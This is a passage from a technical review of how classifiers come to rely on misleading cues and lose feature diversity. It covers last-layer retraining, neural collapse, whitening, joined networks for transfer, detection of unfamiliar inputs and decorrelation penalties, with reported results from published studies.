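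*Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group combines one label with one value of a misleading cue. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest, water birds on land, has only 56 training pictures. Low accuracy in such a group suggests that the classifier uses the misleading cue, but it can have other causes. The network trained on grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on the original pictures, about the same as the network whose training backgrounds matched the bird 95% of the time. The grey-background network could not have learned from its bird pictures that water goes with water birds, so unfamiliar scenery probably lowered its accuracy. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the cues that someone has labelled.

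Linear probes measure whether a cue is available in a network's features. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) trained each probe on data in which every combination of cues was equally common, because otherwise a probe for bird type could score well by detecting the background. They compared two optimisers on pictures of digits stacked with pictures of vehicles. The networks had test errors of 0.1% and 0.0%, but probes for the vehicle had errors of 12.7% and 10.2%, so ordinary test accuracy barely reflected this difference in the features.

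A classifier does not always follow the more available of two cues. On Waterbirds, probes on Springer and colleagues' conventionally trained networks recovered the bird type with 11.7% error and the background with 21.8% error. The bird was the more available cue, yet networks trained on such pictures often follow the background when the two disagree.

*Last-layer retraining* replaces the final linear layer and trains the new one on balanced data, leaving the features unchanged. In effect, it is a linear probe for the label. If worst-group accuracy rises, the features contained useful information that the old layer underused. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the balanced dataset may have been too small to train a good linear classifier.

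Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, but they often don't show which cue in those pixels the classifier is using. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, point out that such methods are unreliable when cues overlap in the image. For example, a cow's coat texture and body shape occupy the same pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) first checks worst-group accuracy to establish that the networks have learned a shortcut, then averages the maps over image regions.

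### Unused cues often remain in the features

Kirichenko and colleagues used last-layer retraining to test whether networks that rely on a misleading cue have also learned the intended one. They trained each network as usual, then fitted a new final layer to a small dataset with groups of equal size. To use more of the data, they fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

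They tested the method on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the misleading cue because very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the misleading cue is words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading cue is mentions of religion, race or other identities.

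| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue usually helps, so a network that stops using that cue loses some average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was close to that of Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it reached 77.7%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) later found that Group DRO's gains came largely from better weights in the final layer, not from better features for the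 intended cue.

These networks had been pretrained on large general datasets, so they may have learned the intended cues then. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small ResNets from scratch on pictures made of two stacked images. The top image was a 0 or a 1, the misleading cue, and the bottom image was the intended cue. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. Yet a new linear classifier could still identify the bottom image well from the networks' features when it was another digit or an item of clothing.

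It did much worse with cars and trucks, the pair that Shah and colleagues had used. For these, the features supported good accuracy only if the top digit was wrong in at least a few training pictures, though 1% was enough. These results are therefore compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network may never learn to compute a harder cue. Whether the network learns the cue depends on how hard it is and how often the training data require it.

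*Complexity Matters* (2024) examined how retraining the final layer changes networks. Worst-group accuracy improved as that layer's weights on units for the misleading cue shrank relative to its weights on units for the intended cue. The features don't change, so the misleading cue can remain as available in them as before.

### Does neural collapse explain why retraining works?

Retraining the final layer on balanced data penalises reliance on the misleading cue. But LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining could also help when the new data had the same group imbalance as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

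They first suspected neural collapse. If it occurred during training, the largest group in each class would mostly determine the class mean, which would bias the final layer towards that group. Features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new final layer trained on them could do better. That layer might approach the *maximum-margin* solution, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Some theory links this solution to good worst-group accuracy.

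To test this, Hill and colleagues tracked NC1 while training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language network, on CivilComments and MultiNLI. Computing NC1 exactly would have required up to 425 GiB of memory for its matrices. They estimated it with random vectors $z$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, using the identity

$$\mathrm{tr}(M)=\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top M z\right],\qquad M=\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger},$$

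and then divided the result by the number of classes. This requires only products of the matrices with vectors, so the matrices never have to be stored.

NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant on all four datasets. It did not approach zero after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten, whereas neural collapse should produce a large gap. A Swin transformer gave similar results on the two image datasets. These runs therefore provide no strong evidence of neural collapse, although networks trained this way often do badly on their worst groups.

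The result may not apply to the features that the final layer receives. For the ResNet-50, the paper lists 100,352 features (2,048 channels × a 7 × 7 grid), which suggests that the researchers measured NC1 before the network averaged each channel over the grid. Averaging removes some variation within classes, so the averaged features could be closer to collapse.

The training settings also made collapse less likely. Hill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. With their optimiser, this decay would shrink a weight that received no gradient by less than 0.002% over the whole Waterbirds run. Weight decay, one of the main causes of neural collapse, therefore had almost no effect. Networks trained from scratch with stronger decay might behave differently.

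The results did not support the other half of the hypothesis either. The new final layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that the data used for retraining had a better balance of groups. They varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, the networks without retraining also got the held-out data.

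Retraining helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, retraining at a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that balance, with an average correlation above 0.9. The correlations were lower on the other two datasets, and each correlation is based on only five levels of balance.

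This also explains the earlier result. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, so a classifier can lower its average error by using the background. LaBonte and colleagues had retrained on part of the official validation set, where the background matches in only half of the pictures of each class. When Hill and colleagues retrained on part of the training set instead, without correcting the class sizes, worst-group accuracy did not improve. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier gains arose largely because the starting networks had been trained with a form of class balancing that lowered their worst-group accuracy.

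Hill and colleagues argue that Automatic Feature Reweighting, a method that seems to need no group labels, balances the groups indirectly. The method weights each held-out example in proportion to $\exp(-\gamma\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the original network assigned to the correct class and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weight depends on $\hat p$. Pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird tend to have a low $\hat p$, so they get more weight.

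### Geometry and reliance in the same networks

The most direct test of the assumed link would be to measure effective rank and cue reliance in many classifiers and correlate the two. The two studies below come close, but neither computes that correlation.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, examined how the final layer treats strong and weak directions. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The usual penalty on the squared weights then becomes

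$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If one direction has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1, the weight in the weaker direction must be 10 times as large to make the same contribution to the score, so its L2 penalty is 100 times as large. A regularised classifier therefore relies more on a cue in a dominant direction, even if a cue in a weak direction is just as informative. The same bias arises without a penalty when gradient descent can separate the classes perfectly, because it then approaches the maximum-margin solution.

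*Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Holstege and colleagues froze the features of fine-tuned networks and trained new linear classifiers on them, with and without whitening. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

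Whitening raises the effective rank close to its maximum but adds no information, because a linear classifier can compute the same functions on the features before and after. The improvement must therefore come from how the classifier weights the cues already in the features. This is evidence that dominant directions can cause reliance on a misleading cue, at least when the final layer is trained separately. This result does not show that networks with a higher effective rank have learned more cues.

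The dominant directions also need not contain the misleading cue. On MultiNLI, whitening made the classifier rely more on weaker directions, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. On Waterbirds, rescaling each channel to a variance of 1 without removing the correlations also shifted the classifier towards weaker directions, though less than whitening did. Yet worst-group accuracy was about 10 points lower than with no rescaling. We therefore can't predict how much a classifier relies on the background just from how much it favours strong directions.

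Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with different learning rates on several datasets with misleading cues, including coloured digits and stacked pictures. Higher rates made the features more compressible, meaning that a small share of the channels accounted for most of the activation. Higher rates also separated the classes better, which is a step towards neural collapse. Contrary to the assumed link, these networks relied less on the misleading cue and more on the intended one.

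However, features can be compressible without being low rank. If each of ten channels responds to a different one of ten equally common classes, 90% of the activations are zero, but the features still vary in nine directions. The experiment does show that features can become more concentrated while reliance on a misleading cue falls, but not that one change caused the other, because the learning rate affected both.

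### Is the fault in the features or the final layer?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated the two by training parts of a network on different data. The misleading cue was unrelated to the label in the clean data but matched it in almost every picture in the skewed data. They trained two networks side by side with some shared layers, so that a final layer could learn from clean data while the features below it learned from skewed data, or the reverse. They tested all the networks on clean data.

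The results for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds illustrate the pattern. The two mixed cases are calculated from the shares of the added error that the paper reports.

| Features trained on | Final layer trained on | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 2.2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 7.4% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |

Across three datasets and four architectures, training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the error that the skew had added. These networks were pretrained, but the share was similar for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch (66% on Waterbirds and 89% on CelebA). Tsoy and Konstantinov call this part of the error "forgetting" of the intended cue in the last layer. The features still contained the cue, however, since a new final layer could use it.

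A skewed final layer did little harm when the features came from clean training. It accounted for at most 18% of the extra error, and usually far less. Most of the extra error arose only when the features made the misleading cue easy to use and the final layer also gave that cue too much weight. Retraining the final layer can therefore correct errors that the features helped to cause.

The remaining 12% to 33% of the added error came from the features, since a final layer trained on plenty of clean data could not remove it. The features account for more of the error when the intended cue is hard to learn and the misleading one predicts the label perfectly, as with the cars and trucks. The features of an ImageNet network also limited how well it could use shape. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its final layer on pictures without their original texture, it classified 34.0% of pictures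 with conflicting shape and texture by shape, up from 21.4%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the share to 81.4%. The original features therefore contained some information about shape, but much less than a network can learn.

How well the intended cue predicts the label also matters. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves, for a simplified model, that standard training learns the intended cue well only if that cue predicts the label with much less error than the misleading cue does. The coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues used do not meet this condition, because colour was the more reliable cue in training. In such cases, retraining the final layer on a balanced dataset may not fix the problem, because the features may represent the intended cue poorly.

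## When does the loss of diversity hurt, and when does it help?

Losing a feature does no harm if the cue it carries never matters in the data the classifier is later used on. The loss can even improve accuracy, because features unrelated to the label add noise. It hurts when someone reuses the features for a new task, or when the classifier has to detect inputs unlike its training data.

### The case for compact features

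A small calculation shows how useless features reduce accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes differ in only one feature, with means of $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and all $d$ features also vary randomly with a variance of 1. A simple classifier reverses the sign of the examples in the second class, averages all $n$ labelled examples, and scores a new input by its product with that average. Its accuracy is approximately

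$$F\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sqrt{\mu^2+d/n}}\right),$$

where $F(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $u$. With $\mu=2$ and 20 examples, accuracy is 97.7% with the useful feature alone and 77% with 499 useless ones added. With 2,000 examples, the useless features hardly matter, and accuracy is 97.4%. Discarding them therefore helps most when labels are scarce. The calculation assumes that someone already knows which feature to keep, whereas a network has to learn this from data.

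Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found a similar benefit in image classifiers. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. Seven of the eight alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy improved accuracy significantly, by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. These seven also separated the classes more clearly in the last hidden layer. The researchers attribute the improvement to the loss of variation within classes.

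Several results from earlier sections agree with this. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new images usually rose as the classes tightened. In Nam and colleagues' comparison, the digit classifier with the fewest features had the highest test accuracy. Yunis also found a very rough tendency for networks with lower-rank weights to generalise better, until the rank became too low for the task. Yunis suggests that the minimum rank differs between tasks. Ten-class image classification may need few directions, while a language model may need many because it has to memorise rare words.

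There are exceptions, such as the DenseNet whose ImageNet accuracy fell by almost three points late in training. The evidence is also mostly correlational. Changing the objective or the weight decay also changes much else about a network, so the improvement may not come from the loss of directions.

### The same networks on new tasks

Kornblith and colleagues then froze their networks and trained linear probes on eight other image datasets. The table gives accuracy for five of the nine objectives. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax scores each class only by the angle between the features and that class's weights.

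| Training objective | ImageNet | Probe, car models | Probe, flowers | Probe, pet breeds | Average over eight tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 91.9% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 56.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 75.3% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
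| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 46.7% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best features for most other tasks. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate at recognising car models.

The exception was pet breeds, where several of the alternatives beat ordinary cross-entropy. This is probably because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, so a network trained on it must keep the differences between breeds. ImageNet has only broad classes for cars, such as convertible and minivan, so differences between car models count as variation within a class.

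Fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the new task, removed most of the gap. Kornblith and colleagues compared 18 networks with CKA and found that the layers were very similar across objectives until about the last third, so fine-tuning only had to rebuild the late layers.

*Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* inserts a small fully connected network between the features and the classifier during training. The features before the inserted layers keep more variation within classes and transfer better. This is consistent with the ConvNeXt measurements, in which only the layers closest to the loss had similar channels. Someone who wants to reuse a classifier may do better with an earlier layer than with the last one, although a linear probe usually separates the original classes less well there.

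### Joining ten networks

Zhang and Bottou tested whether a single training run misses features that other runs learn. They trained identical networks that differed only in their random seeds, then trained one linear classifier on the networks' concatenated features. If every run had learned the same features, this classifier would do no better than one trained on a single network's features.

They made this precise with a definition of information. For a representation $\Phi$ and a data distribution $P$, let

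$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell\big(w^\top\Phi(x),y\big)\right]$$

be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach. Adding features can never raise this value, because the classifier can give them zero weight. $\Phi_1$ contains information that $\Phi_2$ lacks if

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)<C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

The definition counts only what a linear classifier can use. Mutual information, the usual measure from information theory, would be unsuitable because no features could score higher on it than the raw pixels.

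Suppose two networks both reach the lowest expected loss that any representation allows. Joining their features cannot lower the loss further, so neither network has information that the other lacks. But this holds only for the distribution $P$. If every cow in $P$ stands on grass and nothing else does, a network with only a grass feature and one with only a shape feature carry equivalent information. On pictures with varied backgrounds, the grass network would gain a great deal from the shape feature.

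If adding features from networks trained in other runs raises accuracy on a new task, those networks had learned useful features that the first one lacked. Zhang and Bottou applied this test to ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using probes trained for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of thousands of species.

| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
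|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

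Joining ten networks added 2.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet but 11.7 on iNaturalist. The single wide network, with 375 million parameters, was slightly better than the ten on ImageNet, but on iNaturalist it beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by less than one point. The number of features given to the probe doesn't explain the gap on iNaturalist, because four joined networks and the wide network both supply 8,192 features, and the joined ones were 7.8 points more accurate there.

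Training four networks as one gave much less benefit than training them separately. Zhang and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to each part of this joint network and measured its accuracy on the ImageNet training images. One part reached 74.3%, while the others reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern, as it might have in Allen-Zhu and Li's jointly trained networks. The joint network was still four points better than a single ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, so the weaker parts may have helped.

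A deeper network did not learn the missing features either. Joining ten ResNet-152 networks raised accuracy from 39.7% to 52.7% on iNaturalist, but only from 77.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet.

The same thing can happen when the task stays the same but the source of the data changes. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, used for tumour detection. Zhang and Bottou trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. Average accuracy was 66.6% when they started from the features of one network and 76.5% when they started from the joined features of 20 networks. The standard deviation between runs fell from 9.8 points to 0.5, which suggests that a single run's success at the new hospital depended heavily on which features it happened to learn.

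As with the five saved copies of a single network, the diagnostic does not show which features are missing, and some of the gain could come from combining noisy versions of cues that every network learned.

The loss of diversity also hurts less when the new task has enough data for fine-tuning. On iNaturalist, the ten joined networks led the wide network by 10.9 points with linear probes. When the researchers fine-tuned each of the ten separately before joining them, the lead over a fine-tuned wide network was 2.1 points on iNaturalist and about half a point on CIFAR-100.

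### Later replications at equal cost

Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train as one, so a fair comparison should hold computation fixed. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, compared four joined ResNet-50 networks with a single wider network of the same size. Joining smaller networks improved transfer accuracy by 9% with no extra pretraining computation.

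Yunis found the same effect with smaller images. Ten ResNet-18 networks with 11 million parameters each, trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, reached a probe accuracy of 29.8% on CIFAR-100. A network four times as wide, with 181 million parameters, reached 25.1% despite using more computation. The result extended to language models. Six small transformers trained on simple stories predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia better than one transformer three times as wide that used a similar amount of computation, but they were slightly worse at predicting new stories.

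Wide networks can also learn features that narrow ones do not. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, tried to reconstruct each feature of a wide network as a weighted sum of features from many narrow networks, which together had at least as many parameters. This worked well with networks half as wide, but not with much narrower ones. Linear classifiers on the narrow networks' combined features were also less accurate on the original task than classifiers on the wide network's features.

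The reverse reconstruction also failed, so the narrow networks had features that the wide one lacked, but these did not improve accuracy. Duzgun and colleagues measured performance only on the training task, which makes their results compatible with the transfer experiments. Extra width adds features that improve accuracy on the original task, but the features missing from the wide network may matter only on a different task.

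### Missing features for a familiar task

A network can lack features for a task even if that task was part of its training data. Yang and colleagues show this with two possible features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. Positive examples lie at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and negative examples at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The training data combine four subtasks, each leaving out one of these points. In each subtask, half the examples lie at the one remaining point of the class that lost a point, and a quarter lie at each of the other class's two points.

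No straight line classifies all four points correctly, so the best linear classifier for the combined data misclassifies the rarest one. If that point is $(-1,0)$, the rule $\varphi_1>0.5$ classifies the other three correctly, so the network can drop $\varphi_2$.

For the two subtasks with one positive point, a new linear classifier can still reach 100% accuracy using $\varphi_1$ alone. In the other two, the positive examples have $\varphi_1$ values of 1 and −1, and the negative examples lie between them at 0. No threshold on $\varphi_1$ classifies more than 75% of the examples correctly, while $\varphi_2$ would have allowed 100%. More training data would not help, because dropping $\varphi_2$ is optimal for the mixture.

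The example assumes that training keeps only the features it needs. Weight decay can cause this, but real networks often retain more. As evidence from practice, Yang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' comparison of DNA models. Supervised models, chosen for each task by an automated procedure, averaged 0.761 on a set of genomic tasks, compared with 0.725 for the best of eight models pretrained on broad genomic data. The two kinds of model also differed in architecture and training method, so missing features are only one possible explanation.

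### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for tissue slides should be able to flag a satellite picture as unfamiliar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* examines networks trained on a single domain, where all classes share a sensor, style or type of subject. The cues that distinguish this domain from others, such as the look of stained tissue, are the same for every class, so they don't help predict the label and training may remove them. The paper calls this loss *domain-sensitivity collapse*.

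A linear model shows how a domain shift can go undetected. Let each input be $x=ya+s$, where $y$ is the label, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The features are $z=Ax$. Weight decay removes whatever does not help the scores, so the best $A$ responds only to $a$. If a change of domain shifts an input by some $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, the features change by $A\delta=0$, so no detector that uses only the features can identify the shift.

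For a real network, the paper starts from the split of the covariance into variation between and within classes. If the part within classes becomes small, almost all the variance lies in the $C-1$ or fewer directions between classes. Let $P$ project onto them, and suppose that the average squared length of the remainder, $(I-P)z$, is at most $\tau^2$ for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Then

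$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert z-z'\rVert^2-\lVert Pz-Pz'\rVert^2\Big]\le 4\tau^2 .$$

When $\tau$ is small, the distance from a new input to the training examples depends almost entirely on the class directions. A satellite picture whose values along those directions are typical of one tissue class would therefore be close to the training examples.

The *Mahalanobis distance* should be more sensitive, because it divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction and so amplifies differences in weak directions. In practice, researchers add a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, which limits the amplification. The classifier's confidence has a similar weakness, because the classifier gives little weight to directions that do not separate the classes.

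To test the theory, the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with 2,048 features on eight single-domain datasets, withholding about a third of the classes from each. They then used covariance eigenvalues to measure the effective rank before and after a repair called *teacher-guided training*.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Effective rank per class | Within-class variance fraction | Effective rank after teacher-guided training |
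|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.009 | 12.1 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 0.028 | 18.0 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 117.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 0.072 | 9.9 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 0.651 | 47.0 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 0.065 | 15.9 |
| Waste items | 6 | 79.0 | 13.2 | 0.772 | 64.9 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 61.6 | 0.895 | 389.3 |

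In six datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. Rocks and waste items served as controls because pictures within each class vary widely, and the networks trained on them kept many more directions. Both datasets also had few training pictures, and the rock classifier was only 66.5% accurate, so incomplete learning could have contributed. But scarce data alone does not prevent collapse, since the yoga network had about as many training pictures as the waste network and still collapsed.

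The researchers measured detection by the false alarm rate, the share of familiar pictures that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. For pictures from other domains, the average rate was 25.6% with the Mahalanobis distance and 52.7% with a score based on the classifier's outputs. For withheld classes from the same domain, the Mahalanobis rate was 70.1%.

Effective rank did not reliably predict which datasets would have high false-alarm rates. With the Mahalanobis distance, the false-alarm rate for other domains was only 6.3% on clothing, 12.7% on colon tissue and 13.7% on satellite images, although all three had collapsed. When the researchers switched to DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on varied images, rocks had the highest rate of the eight datasets, at 59.8%. The ranks in the table are for ResNet-50, so this comparison is imperfect.

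One reason may be that the theory assumes unfamiliar inputs also have very little variation outside the class directions. In 38 of 40 ordinary training runs, unfamiliar inputs had more of this variation than familiar ones. The signal was often weak, but a detector that amplifies weak directions can still use it.

### Partial repair with a broader teacher

Teacher-guided training adds some of the missing variation while the network learns to classify. The teacher is a frozen copy of DINOv2. For each training picture, the researchers take the teacher's features $u(x)$, subtract their overall mean $\mu$, and remove the directions that separate the class means:

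$$u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P_{\text{cls}})\big(u(x)-\mu\big).$$

A small extra network $g$ then has to predict this remainder from the classifier's features $z$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos\big(g(z),u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second task. Features that serve only to separate the classes cannot predict the remainder well, so the classifier has a reason to keep others. After training, the researchers discard the teacher and the extra network.

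With the Mahalanobis distance, the average false-alarm rate for other domains fell from 25.6% to 13.9%, and the rate for withheld classes fell from 70.1% to 59.1%. The teacher's own features gave 1.1% for other domains but 81.2% for withheld classes, so the teacher could not replace the classifier. Repeating the procedure with a DINOv2 classifier reduced the rate for other domains only from 22.3% to 21.5%, perhaps because the teacher and student began with very similar features. DINOv2 also lost directions during ordinary fine-tuning on a single domain, and false alarms tended to rise as it did.

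The extra directions did not generally reduce classification accuracy. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 57.8% on food and from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks, so compact features do not always generalise better. It fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses and changed by less than 0.2 points on four datasets. On waste items, accuracy rose by 2.4 points even though the effective rank fell, so the repair cannot work only by increasing the number of directions. The teacher had learned from far more varied pictures, and the particular features it passed on probably matter too.

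### When the lost features are needed

Zhang and Bottou's definition gives a way to state the condition. Let $Q$ be the data a classifier will meet later, $\Phi$ the features it kept, and $\varphi$ one that it lost. The loss has a cost for a linear classifier on $Q$ when

$$C_Q^*(\Phi\cup\{\varphi\})<C_Q^*(\Phi).$$

Losing a feature never improves the best possible classifier, because that classifier could already ignore it. Losing a feature helps only because real classifiers learn from limited or biased data. A useless feature adds noise when examples are few, and a grass feature lowers worst-group accuracy when the classifier learns from biased training pictures to rely on it too much. With enough balanced data, a classifier could learn to ignore both.

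Theory for simple networks suggests that the harm from losing diversity depends on how similar the new task is to the old one. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analysed a two-layer network trained to classify. Its features separated new classes when the inputs resembled the training classes, but could not distinguish inputs unrelated to those classes. *Features are fate* (2024) derives how much data a new task must have before training from scratch beats reusing old features. In deep linear networks, this amount depends on how much the directions needed for the new task overlap with those learned for the old one.

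The range of the original labels affects how likely that overlap is. This may be why weight decay harmed transfer much more for Zhang and Bottou's ten-class network than for their 100-class network.

The amount of feature learning also matters. Features that barely change from their random starting values are of little use for a related task, but if they adapt fully to the first task, the network may be unable to use them to learn a different one. In the experiments in *Features are fate*, nonlinear networks between these extremes avoided negative transfer, in which reusing a trained network gives worse results than training a new one from scratch.

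## What happens when diversity is restored?

If correlated channels, a fading gradient or a single easy cue limits a classifier, changing that factor should change which cues it uses. Researchers have tried changing each of the three, and most of their methods raised accuracy on some test. Few experiments checked whether the network had learned a new cue.

### Penalising correlated channels

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, added a penalty called DeCov to the usual training loss. For each batch of examples, they computed the covariance matrix $C$ of a hidden layer's channels and penalised every entry off its diagonal:

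$$\mathcal L_{\text{DeCov}}=\frac12\left(\lVert C\rVert_F^2-\lVert\mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\right)=\frac12\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2 .$$

They left out the diagonal because they saw no reason to reduce the channels' variances. On a single example, the push on channel $j$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{k\neq j}C_{jk}\,(h_k-\bar h_k),$$

so it is strongest when the channels that correlate with $j$ are far from their averages. The table compares test accuracy with and without DeCov and dropout.

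| Task | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of digits, left | 97.94% | 98.45% | 98.74% | 98.59% |
| Pair of digits, right | 96.75% | 97.39% | 97.99% | 97.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
| ImageNet (Network in Network) | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

Only the digit-pair experiment tests reliance on a misleading cue. The network had to name two digits placed side by side. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test images the two were unrelated. The left digit predicted the right one better than the right predicted the left, so the bias should reduce accuracy more on the right. DeCov raised accuracy by 1.24 points on the right digit and 0.80 on the left. The larger gain on the right suggests that the network relied less on the neighbouring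 digit, but the gains differ by less than half a point.

On CIFAR-10, DeCov lowered training accuracy from 100% to 88.8%, so it may have helped mainly by limiting memorisation. Fine-tuning already trained networks with DeCov did not improve them.

The penalty can also fall without any change in the correlations. Halving every feature divides it by 16, and the final layer can double its weights to keep the scores the same. Weight decay discourages this but does not rule it out. Cogswell and colleagues tracked covariance, not correlation, so smaller features may account for part of the drop they observed. A penalty of zero also does not guarantee many directions. If nine of 64 channels vary independently and the other 55 are dead, every off-diagonal entry is zero, yet the layer has only nine directions, no more than a collapsed ten-class network.

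Woo and colleagues changed the network instead of the loss. They added a layer to ConvNeXt called *global response normalisation*, which makes channels compete. If $X_i$ is the grid of values of channel $i$ for one picture and there are $d$ channels, the layer works in three steps:

1. It measures the overall strength of each channel, $g_i=\lVert X_i\rVert_2$.
2. It divides each strength by the average over all channels, $n_i=g_i\big/\frac1d\sum_j g_j$.
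3. It multiplies each grid by its relative strength, $n_iX_i$.

The layer then adds the result to its input, with two learned parameters that start at zero:

$$X_i\leftarrow X_i+\gamma\,n_iX_i+\beta .$$

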